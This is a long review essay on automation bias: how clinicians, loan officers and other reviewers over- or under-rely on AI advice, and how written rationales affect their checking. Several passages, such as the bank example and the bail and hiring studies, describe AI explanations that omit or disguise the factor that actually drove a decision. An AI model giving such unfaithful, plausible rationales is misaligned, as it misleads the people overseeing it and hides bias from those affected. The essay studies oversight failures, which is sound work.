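In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious mammograms looked on the standard scale. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each one. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

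| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the system's suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they still got more than half of these cases wrong. When the system overstated how suspicious a mammogram was, the least experienced radiologists followed it significantly more than the other groups did.

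The AI was simulated, and its 30 percent error rate is far higher than a hospital would tolerate. The table also compares wrong advice with right advice rather than with no advice. Radiologists working alone would probably have scored in between, so the wrong suggestions likely lowered inexperienced readers' scores by less than the 60-point gap in the table.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a smaller study, had nine readers examine 20 brain scans both with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called 63 percent unremarkable without the AI and only 23 percent with it. For moderately experienced readers, the figure fell from 60 to 47 percent. Very experienced readers stayed at 63 percent. The difference between experienced aneurysm readers and experienced mammogram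 readers may be due to chance, since this study had so few readers, or false aneurysms may be easier for an expert to dismiss.

Language models can mislead doctors too. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. One group was offered ordinary recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The other was offered recommendations with deliberate errors that the researchers had put into three of the six. About 70 percent of each group chose to consult them, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

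Three physicians who didn't know which group a participant belonged to graded the diagnostic reasoning. Scores averaged 84.9 percent with ordinary advice and 73.3 percent when the advice on three of the six cases contained errors, an adjusted difference of 14 points (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Both groups received sound advice on the other three cases, so if the whole loss came from the cases with errors, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. The share of cases in which the participant's top diagnosis was correct fell from 90.5 to 76.1 percent.

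The trial had no group without AI, so some of the gap may come from help the second group didn't get rather than from harm the errors did. It also had no untrained group, so the course may have helped, but it clearly wasn't enough. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, concludes that studies of this kind don't establish how large or lasting the effects are.

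People can also doubt a recommendation and accept it anyway. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) reports an experiment in which 59 nurses and nine physicians each reviewed 21 short cases with an AI recommendation, which was wrong in 11 of them. Participants learned after every case whether the recommendation had been correct, so they could see that the AI was often wrong. They still accepted half of the wrong recommendations, and they rejected 16.5 percent of the correct ones. Yet they rated their trust in the wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower than their trust in the correct ones on a seven-point scale. If a bank's loan officers say in a survey that they are sceptical of a model's recommendations, the bank can't conclude that they reject the bad ones.

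### Checking figures against a table

Medical judgments are hard to verify, so reviewers might do better when the evidence is on the screen. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bias in the Loop* with 2,784 online workers. Each worker saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure supposedly extracted by an AI, and had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves, and they scored the workers' answers on the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

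Workers caught 82 percent of the figures with garbled digits and about 77 percent of those taken from the wrong year or emissions category. But they caught only 31 percent of the figures that were wrong solely because they broke the rules for valid values, although those rules were at the bottom of every screen. They spent about as long on wrong figures (54 seconds) as on right ones (55 seconds).

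At the hypothetical bank, comparing a debt ratio of 44 percent with the 40 percent limit is an easy check, while judging whether an applicant's irregular income counts under the bank's rules is closer to a hard one.

Beck and colleagues also varied how much work it took to disagree. Half the workers only had to mark a figure as incorrect, while the other half also had to type the right one. Those who had to type flagged fewer figures. They missed more real errors but raised fewer false alarms, so accuracy was similar, at 68 percent with typing and 66 percent without. A bank that lets officers accept a recommendation with one click but requires a written justification to reject it should therefore expect fewer rejections, both correct and mistaken.

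Half the workers could also earn a £0.75 bonus for finishing among the most accurate 10 percent, but this made no meaningful difference. The result is weak evidence against the incentive account because the bonus was small and most workers couldn't win it. Wrong figures were also common, whereas Bastani and Cachon's paradox concerns errors that reviewers almost never encounter.

Workers' attitudes towards AI mattered more. About 1,230 of them had answered a survey on AI and automation a week earlier, and those with favourable views missed more errors and were less accurate overall. Sceptics raised more false alarms but made up for it by catching more errors. *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern when 295 people tried to tell real faces from synthetic ones. People with more positive attitudes towards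 AI were worse at telling the faces apart if their guidance was labelled as coming from AI, but general trust in people had no such effect among those whose guidance was labelled as human.

This evidence does not yet justify staffing a review desk with sceptics. The guidance about faces was right only half the time, so ignoring it did not lower accuracy. In the emissions task, rejecting every figure would have scored 57 percent, compared with 43 percent for accepting every figure. If a model is wrong on only one file in fifty, however, accepting everything scores 98 percent, and a sceptic's false alarms could easily outnumber the errors caught.

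### Good advice left unused

Reviewers also reject advice they should have taken, which is called underreliance. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, showed each of 223 dermatologists 24 images of skin lesions. The dermatologists rated each lesion on a scale from definitely benign to definitely malignant, then saw the AI's rating and could revise their own. The researchers told them the AI was 80 percent accurate, and set it to give the wrong rating on five of the 24 images.

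In most cases the dermatologist and the AI were both right or both wrong from the start. The informative cases are those where only one of them was right.

| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Still wrong | 1,245 |
| Wrong | Right | Corrected | 139 |
| Right | Wrong | Still right | 487 |
| Right | Wrong | Now wrong | 82 |

Küper and colleagues summarise these cases with two rates:

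$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{139}{139 + 1{,}245} \approx 10\%$$

$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{487}{487 + 82} \approx 86\%$$

When the AI correctly contradicted the dermatologists, they adopted its answer only one time in ten. Bad advice misled them in 82 cases, while they did not follow good advice in 1,245. Their accuracy rose from 63 to 65 percent, although copying the AI on every image would have given 79 percent.

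The scoring somewhat overstates how much the doctors resisted the AI. The researchers counted any answer near the middle of the scale as wrong, so in some of the 1,245 cases the doctor remained undecided or moved towards the AI's rating, but not far enough to be counted as correct. Still, the typical shift was only about a tenth of the distance to the AI's rating.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo et al., 2024) reports a randomised trial in which some physicians had access to GPT-4 and others had only conventional resources. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 76 percent and those without it scored 74 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The scores don't show whether physicians rejected good suggestions from GPT-4 or never received them.

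Following a machine's advice can also improve results. Sánchez describes a Swedish screening trial of about 106,000 women in which radiologists with AI support detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, while their reading workload fell by 44 percent.

### What tips the balance

Knowledge of the specific task probably explains much of the difference between these results. General practitioners did far worse than the dermatologists when an AI misjudged a skin lesion. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, a survey of 50 general practitioners that used a fictitious AI tool, only 10 percent disagreed with a wrong diagnosis, and those who knew some dermatology did better. Correct advice raised the group's accuracy from 73.6 to 86.8 percent, a much larger gain than the dermatologists got, because the same lack of knowledge that kept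 them from resisting the AI also gave them more to learn from it.

Experience doesn't necessarily make people better at telling good advice from bad. In Küper and colleagues' study, more experienced dermatologists were less likely to follow wrong advice, but also less likely to follow right advice. Dermatologists who trusted the system more were more likely to follow both. Experience and trust mainly changed how readily doctors deferred. Beck and colleagues' sceptics showed a similar pattern, catching more errors but also raising more false alarms.

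Forming a judgment before seeing the advice may also protect against overreliance. The dermatologists had to commit to an answer first, whereas a loan officer usually opens a file with the recommendation at the top. But the general practitioners in the survey also gave a diagnosis before seeing the advice, and most of them still deferred to it. An early answer probably helps only reviewers who have good grounds for it.

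Reviewers accept recommendations more readily when their workload is heavy or the recommendation is hard to check. Romeo and Conti cite earlier work in which people placed more undue trust in automation the harder it was to verify, and they report that increased verification effort reduced complacency towards wrong recommendations. In the emissions experiment, acceptance depended heavily on what people had to verify. The same people, using the same tables, caught most copying errors but missed most rule violations.

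A system's track record should matter too, though the evidence is mixed. Romeo and Conti write that higher accuracy reinforces trust and makes people less critical, but Beck and colleagues found that whether the first three figures were correct or wrong made no meaningful difference to how workers handled the next seven. Three figures may be too few to change anyone's mind. A loan officer might see hundreds of recommendations that agree with the bank's debt policy, and each one seems like another reason to trust the model, even when the applicant's writing style actually drove the recommendation.

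## What adding an explanation does to a reviewer's judgement

A rationale can make a recommendation easier to check, because the reviewer knows where to look. A loan officer who reads "debt-to-income ratio of 44 percent" knows which two figures to compare. But a rationale can also make the recommendation easier to believe, so that the officer doesn't check it. Experiments have found both effects. Much of the apparent conflict between them comes from differences in how easily people could check the answer and in what the researchers measured.

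### Right and wrong advice

Suppose a bank starts attaching rationales to its model's recommendations and finds that officers now accept more of them. That is good news if the extra acceptances are of right recommendations and bad news if they are of wrong ones. Overall accuracy doesn't settle which it is. For a yes-or-no decision, let *p* be the share of recommendations that are right, and let *a*<sub>R</sub> and *a*<sub>W</sub> be the shares of right and wrong recommendations that the reviewer accepts. Then

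$$\text{accuracy} = p\,a_R + (1-p)(1-a_W).$$

If an explanation raises a reviewer's acceptance rates for right and wrong recommendations by the same amount *d*, the reviewer's accuracy changes by *d*(2*p* − 1), where *p* is the share of the model's recommendations that are right. For example, suppose an officer accepts 70 percent of right recommendations and 50 percent of wrong ones, and a rationale raises both figures by 20 points. The officer's accuracy rises from 68 to 84 percent if the model is right 90 percent of the time, but stays at 60 percent if the model is right half the time. In both cases, the officer is no better at telling good advice from bad, and now catches 30 percent of the model's errors instead of 50 percent.

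When a study pairs people with a very accurate model and reports only accuracy, any persuasive explanation will tend to look useful. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) criticise earlier work for this in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. If the model outperforms the people, a gain in accuracy from explanations may mean that people understood the model better, or only that they deferred to it more.

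### Screening entries for a health prize

*The Narrative AI Advantage?*, by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, reports a field experiment that measured how much a written rationale adds to a bare recommendation. The experiment took place at MIT Solve, a programme that funds social enterprises, and used 48 entries drawn at random from the 531 submitted to a 2024 competition on access to health care. The screeners, 72 people connected with the programme and 156 students and recent graduates, made 3,002 decisions about whether to pass an entry to the next round.

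OpenAI's GPT-4 had assessed every entry against the programme's five criteria. Three were factual, such as whether the invention had reached the prototype stage, and two were matters of opinion, such as whether the entry was good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time. Each screener worked under two of three conditions: no AI recommendation, a recommendation for each criterion, or a recommendation with a rationale of around 200 words. In every condition, screeners could read the full entry while a timer counted down from two and a half minutes. They could open an AI-written summary even in the condition without recommendations, so they were not entirely unaided there.

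The table shows how often screeners' decisions matched GPT-4's. The figures for the two kinds of rejection follow from the paper's regression estimates.

| GPT-4's recommendation | No recommendation shown | Recommendation only | Recommendation and rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| All entries | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Reject on a factual criterion | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Reject on a matter of opinion | 24% | 44% | 56% |

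Nearly all of the rise in agreement with GPT-4 came from the bare recommendation. Adding the rationale raised agreement by 2 points overall, and it made no detectable difference when GPT-4 recommended passing an entry or rejecting it on factual grounds. When GPT-4 recommended rejecting an entry on a matter of opinion, the rationale raised agreement by a further 12 points. These were the recommendations that screeners working without GPT-4's help disagreed with most. The effects were similar for people connected with the programme and for the students.

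Mouse tracking may help explain why. When GPT-4 rejected an entry on factual grounds and gave a rationale, screeners who clicked around the entry more were more likely to overrule the rejection. When it rejected an entry on a matter of opinion and gave no rationale, screeners who clicked more were more likely to agree, perhaps because they had looked for a reason and thought they had found it. Lane and colleagues suggest that a rationale makes this search seem unnecessary. The pattern can't establish that, because clicks are a crude measure of thought and the screeners chose how much to click.

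Accounts of this experiment differ on whether the extra agreement improved decisions. In the working paper, screeners who saw only the recommendation chose better entries, as rated by outside judges, than those who also saw the rationale or those who had no AI. The abstract of a later conference paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), reports that both AI groups outperformed screeners without AI, and that the rationale brought no improvement over the bare recommendation. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) quotes a newer version in which bare recommendations improved decisions and rationales did not. All three accounts report that the recommendation helped, and none reports that the rationale itself improved decisions. It remains unclear whether screeners who also read the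 rationale did better than those with no AI.

The newer version also describes the mistakes screeners made. According to Wright, screeners who saw rationales rejected substantially more entries that an independent expert panel would have advanced. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a company blog post about the same version, adds that they passed fewer entries that the panel would have rejected. That trade-off may suit a fraud department, but it suits an innovation prize less well because rejected entries get no second look.

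For each criterion, GPT-4 wrote its reasoning and a short explanation, then gave a probability that the entry met the criterion. Its recommendation depended on whether that probability reached 75 percent. Lane and colleagues treat the rationales as plausible narratives, not as insight into how the model works. The experiment had no paired-input test, so nobody knows which features of an entry drove GPT-4's recommendations or how many of them the rationales mentioned. Its results show how a plausible explanation affects a reviewer, whether or not the explanation is faithful. The conference abstract reports that agreement depended on how persuasive a rationale was and how consistent it was across the five criteria, and a model can write persuasive, consistent rationales without reporting what drove its recommendations.

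### Judging answers to exam problems

The false-trust experiment by Palod and colleagues had an answer key, whereas MIT Solve had none for whether an entry deserved an outside reviewer's time. Palod and colleagues recruited people who had finished high school and gave each one eight mathematics, physics or chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with DeepSeek-R1's answers, four right and four wrong. Participants earned 25 cents for each answer they judged correctly. The problems were meant to be too hard for participants to solve themselves, but not so hard that they couldn't follow an explanation.

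Each of the five groups had 25 people and saw the answer either alone or with one of four kinds of explanation. The paper's main measure, false trust, is the share of accepted answers that were wrong, so it depends on the mix of right and wrong answers as well as on the reader. People who accept 75 percent of right answers and 54 percent of wrong ones have a false-trust rate of 42 percent when half the answers are wrong, and 7 percent when a tenth are. The share of wrong answers that people accepted is easier to compare across settings, and it can be calculated from the paper's tables. Participants who saw the trace accepted 64.5 percent of all answers, and 41.9 percent of those were wrong, so they accepted a wrong answer in 27 percent of all cases. Since half the answers were wrong, they accepted 54 percent of the wrong ones.

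| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 54% |
| Reasoning trace | 75% | 54% | 60% |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% | 56% |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who read the trace accepted far more of the right answers and no more of the wrong ones, so they were better at telling the two apart. They judged as many answers correctly as the people who saw arguments on both sides. The table therefore doesn't support the study's conclusion that traces make people accept answers regardless of whether they are right. It is consistent with the same conclusion about one-sided arguments, though the rise in acceptance of wrong answers is small.

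The paper also reports that only the two-sided arguments led people both to accept more right answers and to reject more wrong ones than they did with the answer alone. But its own figures show that the summary of the trace did this too, by a smaller margin.

Most of these differences are too small to support firm conclusions. Each group made about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so chance could easily produce gaps of more than 10 points between groups. The drop from 54 to 47 percent with two-sided arguments and the rise to 58 percent with one-sided arguments are both within that range. The 15-point rise in right answers accepted with the trace is barely large enough to distinguish from chance, and it is less certain still because each person made four judgements. The paper's tables include no significance tests.

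Another analysis in the paper supports its conclusion better. After each problem, participants rated whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. The acceptance rates below combine the paper's figures for helpful and unhelpful explanations.

| Explanation | Share rated helpful | Right answers accepted, if helpful | Wrong answers accepted, if helpful | Wrong answers accepted, if unhelpful |
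|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | 57% | 89% | 84% | 22% |
| Summary of the trace | 64% | 83% | 71% | 18% |
| Argument for the answer | 83% | 79% | 60% | 50% |
| Arguments for and against | 72% | 73% | 45% | 50% |

People who found a trace helpful accepted almost every answer, right or wrong. The trace had no overall effect on acceptance of wrong answers because it discouraged readers from accepting them about as often as it persuaded them to. By contrast, people who found arguments for and against an answer helpful still rejected more than half of the wrong answers. People rated helpfulness after judging the answers, so some may have called an explanation helpful because they had already decided the answer was right. The pattern is therefore consistent with persuasion but can't prove it.

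The best format also depended on participants' prior knowledge. Among those who said they couldn't solve a problem, 47 percent of judgements were correct with the answer alone and 59 percent with the trace, the best result of the five formats. Those who thought they might solve it given time did best with two-sided arguments, at 64 percent, compared with 47 percent with the answer alone. Based on these results, a bank could not expect one format to suit every officer.

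The helpfulness ratings are also relevant to the difference between plausible and faithful explanations. Participants most often said they had learned how the AI reached its answer when they had read the one-sided argument, and least often when they had read the trace. The trace was the only text that R1, the model that produced the answer, had written on the way to it. A trace can itself be unfaithful, but the one-sided argument came from a different model, DeepSeek-V3, which had no access to R1's reasoning. V3 was arguing for a conclusion it had been given.

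Ruth Cohen and colleagues have already had to soften a similar claim. In their studies, people caught 16.2 percent of a model's errors when they saw the model's fluent explanation and 37.5 percent when they saw only its estimated probability of being right. The first version of their paper described this as a "Persuasion Paradox", according to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026). In an August 2026 revision, they dropped the phrase and reported that the differences in error-catching between the four kinds of support fell just short of significance (*p* = .055). They now conclude in the abstract that no single kind of support works everywhere.

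Professional knowledge may protect people from a persuasive rationale, but the evidence conflicts. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes a study in *Nature Medicine* in which primary care physicians and lay people looked at images of skin. Plausible reasons persuaded the lay people more than the physicians. The MIT Solve experiment found no such difference between insiders and students. A physician can compare a stated reason with the image, but experience of running a prize may be little help in refuting an opinion about an entry's quality.

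### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

The view that explanations mainly persuade draws heavily on a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues. As Palod and colleagues summarise it, explanations made people agree with an AI more often whether or not it was correct. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, even explanations written by humans had this effect. The people and the AI in the study were about equally good at the tasks, so deferring to the AI could not by itself raise accuracy much. An article in Communications of the ACM on why people struggle to use AI advice well concludes more generally that explanations help much less than designers expected and can make matters worse.

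Vasconcelos and colleagues accept the finding but dispute that it is inevitable. One of the tasks in the 2021 study was reading comprehension, where following the AI's explanation takes about as much effort as reading the passage and answering the question. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* reports that Vasconcelos was not surprised people took the AI's word under those conditions. Her group predicted that explanations would reduce overreliance if they made checking the AI's answer much easier than doing the task, and tested this in five experiments with 731 people.

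Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time. Some saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the suggested route highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the highlighted route went through a wall.

Highlighting the route made no difference to overreliance on small mazes, which people could solve at a glance, and no clear difference on medium ones. On large mazes of 50 by 50 squares, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong suggestions and chose the right exit more often. Checking whether a highlighted route crosses a wall is much less work than solving a maze of that size.

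The format of the explanation also mattered. Participants who received the same route in words ("left, up, right") beside the maze accepted about as many wrong suggestions as people who received no explanation. In another variant, the highlighting turned blue from the point where the route crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong suggestion. Language models' explanations are mostly in words, the format that didn't help here, although a list of turns is unusually tedious to check.

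Participants also checked more when the pay was higher, accepting fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent. The bonus in the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues had no such effect, but it was not paid for every correct answer. In the last maze experiment, people placed a higher monetary value on explanations that were easy to follow and on explanations of harder mazes.

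A loan officer's incentive to check a model's recommendation depends on the effort of checking and on the officer's own estimate of the model's error rate, and an explanation can lower both. Suppose a correct decision earns $10 and the officer thinks one recommendation in ten is wrong, so a check is worth $1. Reading the whole application takes $2 worth of effort, so the officer doesn't check. A rationale that points to the two relevant figures reduces the effort to 50 cents' worth, and now the officer checks. But if the same rationale is so fluent that the officer's estimate of the error rate drops to 3 percent, a check is worth only 30 cents, which is less than the effort it takes, and the officer skips it.

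The maze experiments mostly measured how much effort the explanations saved, because Vasconcelos and colleagues deliberately kept persuasion out. They didn't reveal the AI's accuracy, gave no feedback during the main task, avoided describing the AI in human terms, and reminded people that they could reject its suggestions. A highlighted line also contains no argument. The rationales at MIT Solve did contain arguments, and screeners could check little in them on matters of opinion.

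In a 2024 paper that Palod's group drew on for its design, Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer, and that explanations don't do this in most of the tasks researchers have studied. The results from MIT Solve partly fit this argument. Where screeners could look up a fact, such as whether a prototype existed, the rationale didn't make them more compliant, but it didn't clearly make them more critical either. If the ability to check were all that mattered, a rationale that pointed to the relevant fact should have exposed some of GPT-4's errors, but agreement with its factual rejections fell only from 82 to 79 percent, which could be chance.

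An explanation can lead people to reject good advice by giving them something to disagree with. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making* describes a field experiment at a large fashion company whose employees decided how many products to send to each store. They used either a model whose workings they could follow or an opaque one that performed about equally well. When employees felt very uncertain, those with the opaque model accepted more of its recommendations and got better results. We would expect the opposite if explanations only made advice more persuasive, which is another reason to count rejections of good advice as well as acceptances of bad advice.

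### Why an unfaithful rationale can pass the check

A route that leads from the start of a maze to an exit without crossing a wall proves that the exit is correct, however the AI found it. If the AI had guessed the exit from its position and drawn the route afterwards, the route would be an unfaithful explanation, but a person who traced it would still reach the right conclusion about the maze. Verification in Fok and Weld's sense tests whether the answer is correct, not whether the stated reasons produced it.

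The same applies to the applicant at the invented bank with a debt ratio of 44 percent. By the standard of the maze experiments, citing the ratio is an excellent explanation, because checking it takes almost no effort. But the check gives the same result whether the ratio or the writing style drove the recommendation. Making explanations easier to verify can protect reviewers from wrong answers while leaving them with a false belief about the model.

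An explanation also gives less protection against wrong answers when a decision involves discretion. Suppose the bank lets officers use their judgement for ratios between 35 and 40 percent. The model recommends rejecting an applicant at 38 percent and cites the ratio, a late payment last year and a recent change of job. It omits the applicant's large savings and the chatty personal statement that actually tipped the recommendation. The officer can confirm in a minute that all three stated reasons are true, but they don't prove that rejection is right, because that depends on how they weigh against the savings. The officer has no visible error to catch, unlike reviewers in the maze task, where the researchers had built the explanations so that a wrong turn always showed up as a line through a wall.

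Arguments on both sides would probably have included the savings, so there is good reason to expect them to improve decisions like this one, but they might not have included the writing. In the exam experiment, DeepSeek-V3 wrote the arguments for and against R1's answers, and it could do this without knowing what had led R1 to them. A two-sided explanation can therefore help a reviewer judge a recommendation better without faithfully explaining how the model reached it.

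According to ScienceBlog, a study led by Maria De-Arteaga of the University of Texas found that explanations did not make people's decisions better or fairer. Explanations can give reviewers a false sense that a decision is fair.

Reviewers respond when an explanation shows that a model relied on an objectionable factor. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) describes an experiment in which participants acted as lenders and received an AI's predictions of which borrowers would default. When the explanations revealed that the AI penalised borrowers who were women or not White, participants were more likely to override its recommendation, even though following it would have maximised profit. Leaving such a factor out of an explanation can therefore change the decision, because a lender who would have objected to the factor doesn't know it was used.

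When their bonuses depended on repayment, some lenders in Chan's study sought out the AI's predictions but avoided the explanations. They became more willing to look at the explanations when these were framed as purely financial.

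## Whether reviewers notice that a reason is missing

When a rationale omits the factor that determined a model's recommendation, reviewers can object only if they notice the omission themselves. To test whether people notice, researchers have either deleted a step from a model's reasoning or hidden the determining factor. Readers noticed a deleted step less than half the time and almost never reported a hidden factor.

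### Deleted steps

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 online workers a picture and a short description of a social situation, followed by a model's step-by-step reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. Workers said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. They also rated, on 7-point scales, how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

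OpenAI's GPT-4V wrote the original reasoning, and another model and two people checked that it was sound. The researchers then either left the reasoning unchanged or introduced one flaw. For an omission, they removed a sentence that the verdict depended on and edited the surrounding text so that it still read smoothly. For a contradiction, they rewrote a sentence so that it conflicted with an earlier one. For an invention, they added a plausible detail that appeared in neither the picture nor the description. Half the verdicts were right and half were wrong, according to the test set that supplied the situations.

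| Reasoning | Readers who flagged an error | When the verdict was right | When the verdict was wrong | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | 4% | 27% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 31% | 48% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 55% | 82% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invention | 66.3% | 51% | 78% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Some readers flagged errors even in clean reasoning. An omission raised that rate by 24 percentage points, an invention by 51 and a contradiction by 54. An omission gives readers no sentence to object to, and they may supply an obvious step themselves without noticing that it is missing. Omissions were also the most common flaw in untampered reasoning from six models.

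On average, an omission lowered agreement by only 0.2 points and trust by 0.4, but the effect depended on whether the verdict was right. When the verdict was right, an omission lowered agreement from 5.86 to 5.15 and trust from 4.45 to 3.72, so some readers did mark down a correct verdict for incomplete reasoning. When the verdict was wrong, readers mostly disagreed with it anyway, and the omission made no difference to trust. Each group had only about 100 readers, so the exact sizes of the drops are uncertain.

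Readers who missed a flaw gave the system an average trust rating of 3.12, close to the rating for clean reasoning, while those who flagged one gave it 1.99. Spotting the flaw may have lowered their trust, but people who dislike a verdict may both distrust the system and look harder for mistakes. The table supports the second explanation, since even with clean reasoning, 27 percent of readers reported an error when the verdict was wrong, compared with 4 percent when it was right. Readers seem to scrutinise reasoning less when they accept its conclusion. A loan officer who sees a ratio of 44 percent and a recommendation to reject is in that position.

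Confident wording also reduced scrutiny. Park and colleagues gave each piece of reasoning a hedged, neutral or confident tone by changing words such as "perhaps" and "definitely". Readers flagged errors in 50.4 percent of the hedged versions, 47.0 percent of the neutral ones and 40.5 percent of the confident ones, while agreement and trust barely changed. These figures are too low to cover only flawed reasoning, so they seem to include versions without flaws. Readers of the confident versions may therefore have raised fewer false alarms as well as missed more flaws, although the effect of tone was largest for omissions.

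The wording of the question could have raised or lowered the 39.4 percent. Someone who noticed a gap might have answered no because they didn't consider it "a factual or logical error". But the question also prompts people to look for errors, and a loan officer gets no such prompt with each file.

### Hidden drivers

A hidden driver is probably harder to notice than a deleted step. Suppose the model at the invented bank writes that the applicant's debt ratio is 44 percent, that the limit is 40 percent, and that the bank should therefore reject the application. If someone deletes the sentence about the limit, a careful reader can see that the argument is incomplete. But the full argument has no gap, even though it omits the applicant's writing style, which drove the decision. The 39.4 percent therefore doesn't measure how often the bank's officers would notice a hidden driver, and that rate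 is probably much lower.

In a hiring experiment closer to the bank's situation, *When Bias Backfires* (Kuhl and Bush, 2025) asked people to act as hiring managers and choose between two candidates in each of 60 trials. Participants made the first 20 choices alone, the next 20 with recommendations from a supposed AI assistant, and the last 20 alone again. Each candidate's profile had a photograph and scores for experience, education, references and soft skills.

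In 14 of the 20 trials with recommendations, one candidate was a man and the other a woman. The assistant recommended the man every time for about half the participants and the woman every time for the rest. About half of each group also saw a counterfactual explanation, a statement of what would have changed the recommendation. According to the explanation, the assistant would have recommended the rejected candidate if that candidate had scored higher on an attribute such as education. Participants could confirm from the profiles that the rejected candidate had the lower score. But a higher score would not have changed the recommendation, because gender alone determined it in these trials.

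Only 8 of the 294 participants in the main analysis reported any systematic bias. Many others had looked for a pattern, and 51 offered theories about how the assistant worked, such as that it favoured education or the candidate on the left. The real pattern was not subtle, since a fair coin lands the same way 14 times in a row only about once in 8,000 tries.

Some participants may have suspected bias without reporting it, since Kuhl and Bush asked only whether participants had noticed anything about the tool, and answering was optional. The count also combines people who saw explanations with people who didn't, so it doesn't show whether the explanations helped hide the pattern. Participants followed about 70 percent of the recommendations when the candidates were similarly qualified. The explanations didn't significantly change that rate or participants' reported trust in the assistant.

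A loan officer would have a much harder time noticing that a reason is missing, because the influences that Arcuschin and colleagues found shifted approvals by only a few points, and an officer sees only one version of each file.

### The same advice with different reasons

If reviewers rarely discover a factor that a model's explanation leaves out, their opinion of the model may depend on what the explanation happens to include. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2020) found an early sign of this with 41 law students with some knowledge of bail decisions. The researchers built a model that predicted whether a defendant would flee or commit another crime if released. They designed it to use race and gender, which the students had said it should not use, and to ignore past jail terms and missed court dates, which the students had said it should consider.

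Each student saw either the model's actual rules or one of three explanations of the model, and said whether they would trust it enough to deploy it.

| What the student saw | Race and gender included | Jail terms and missed court dates included | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | Yes | No | 9.1% |
| An explanation | Yes | Yes | 10% |
| An explanation | No | No | 70% |
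| An explanation | No | Yes | 88% |

With only about ten students in each group, the difference between 70 and 88 percent means little, but the difference between the two groups that saw race and gender and the two that didn't is far too large to be chance. In their written comments, the students also mostly gave the presence or absence of race and gender as their reason.

All three explanations made the same prediction as the model for at least 97 percent of defendants. An explanation can do this without mentioning the features that the model uses, as long as it uses others that are correlated with them. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove this with a simple case. Suppose that two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, always have the same value, and that the model *B* uses only $x_2$ while the explanation *E* uses only $x_1$:

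$$B(x_1, x_2) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } x_2 \ge 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad E(x_1, x_2) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } x_1 \ge 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The explanation matches the model on every real case, even if $x_2$ is a feature the model should not use. A paired-input test would show where the two differ. Six other students could explore several explanations and ask, for example, how the model treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the model.

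The law students judged the model as a whole. *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022) looked at what people do with individual recommendations. This is the study ScienceBlog described. The researchers showed 600 people 14 short biographies and paid them a small bonus for each one they correctly identified as a professor's or a teacher's.

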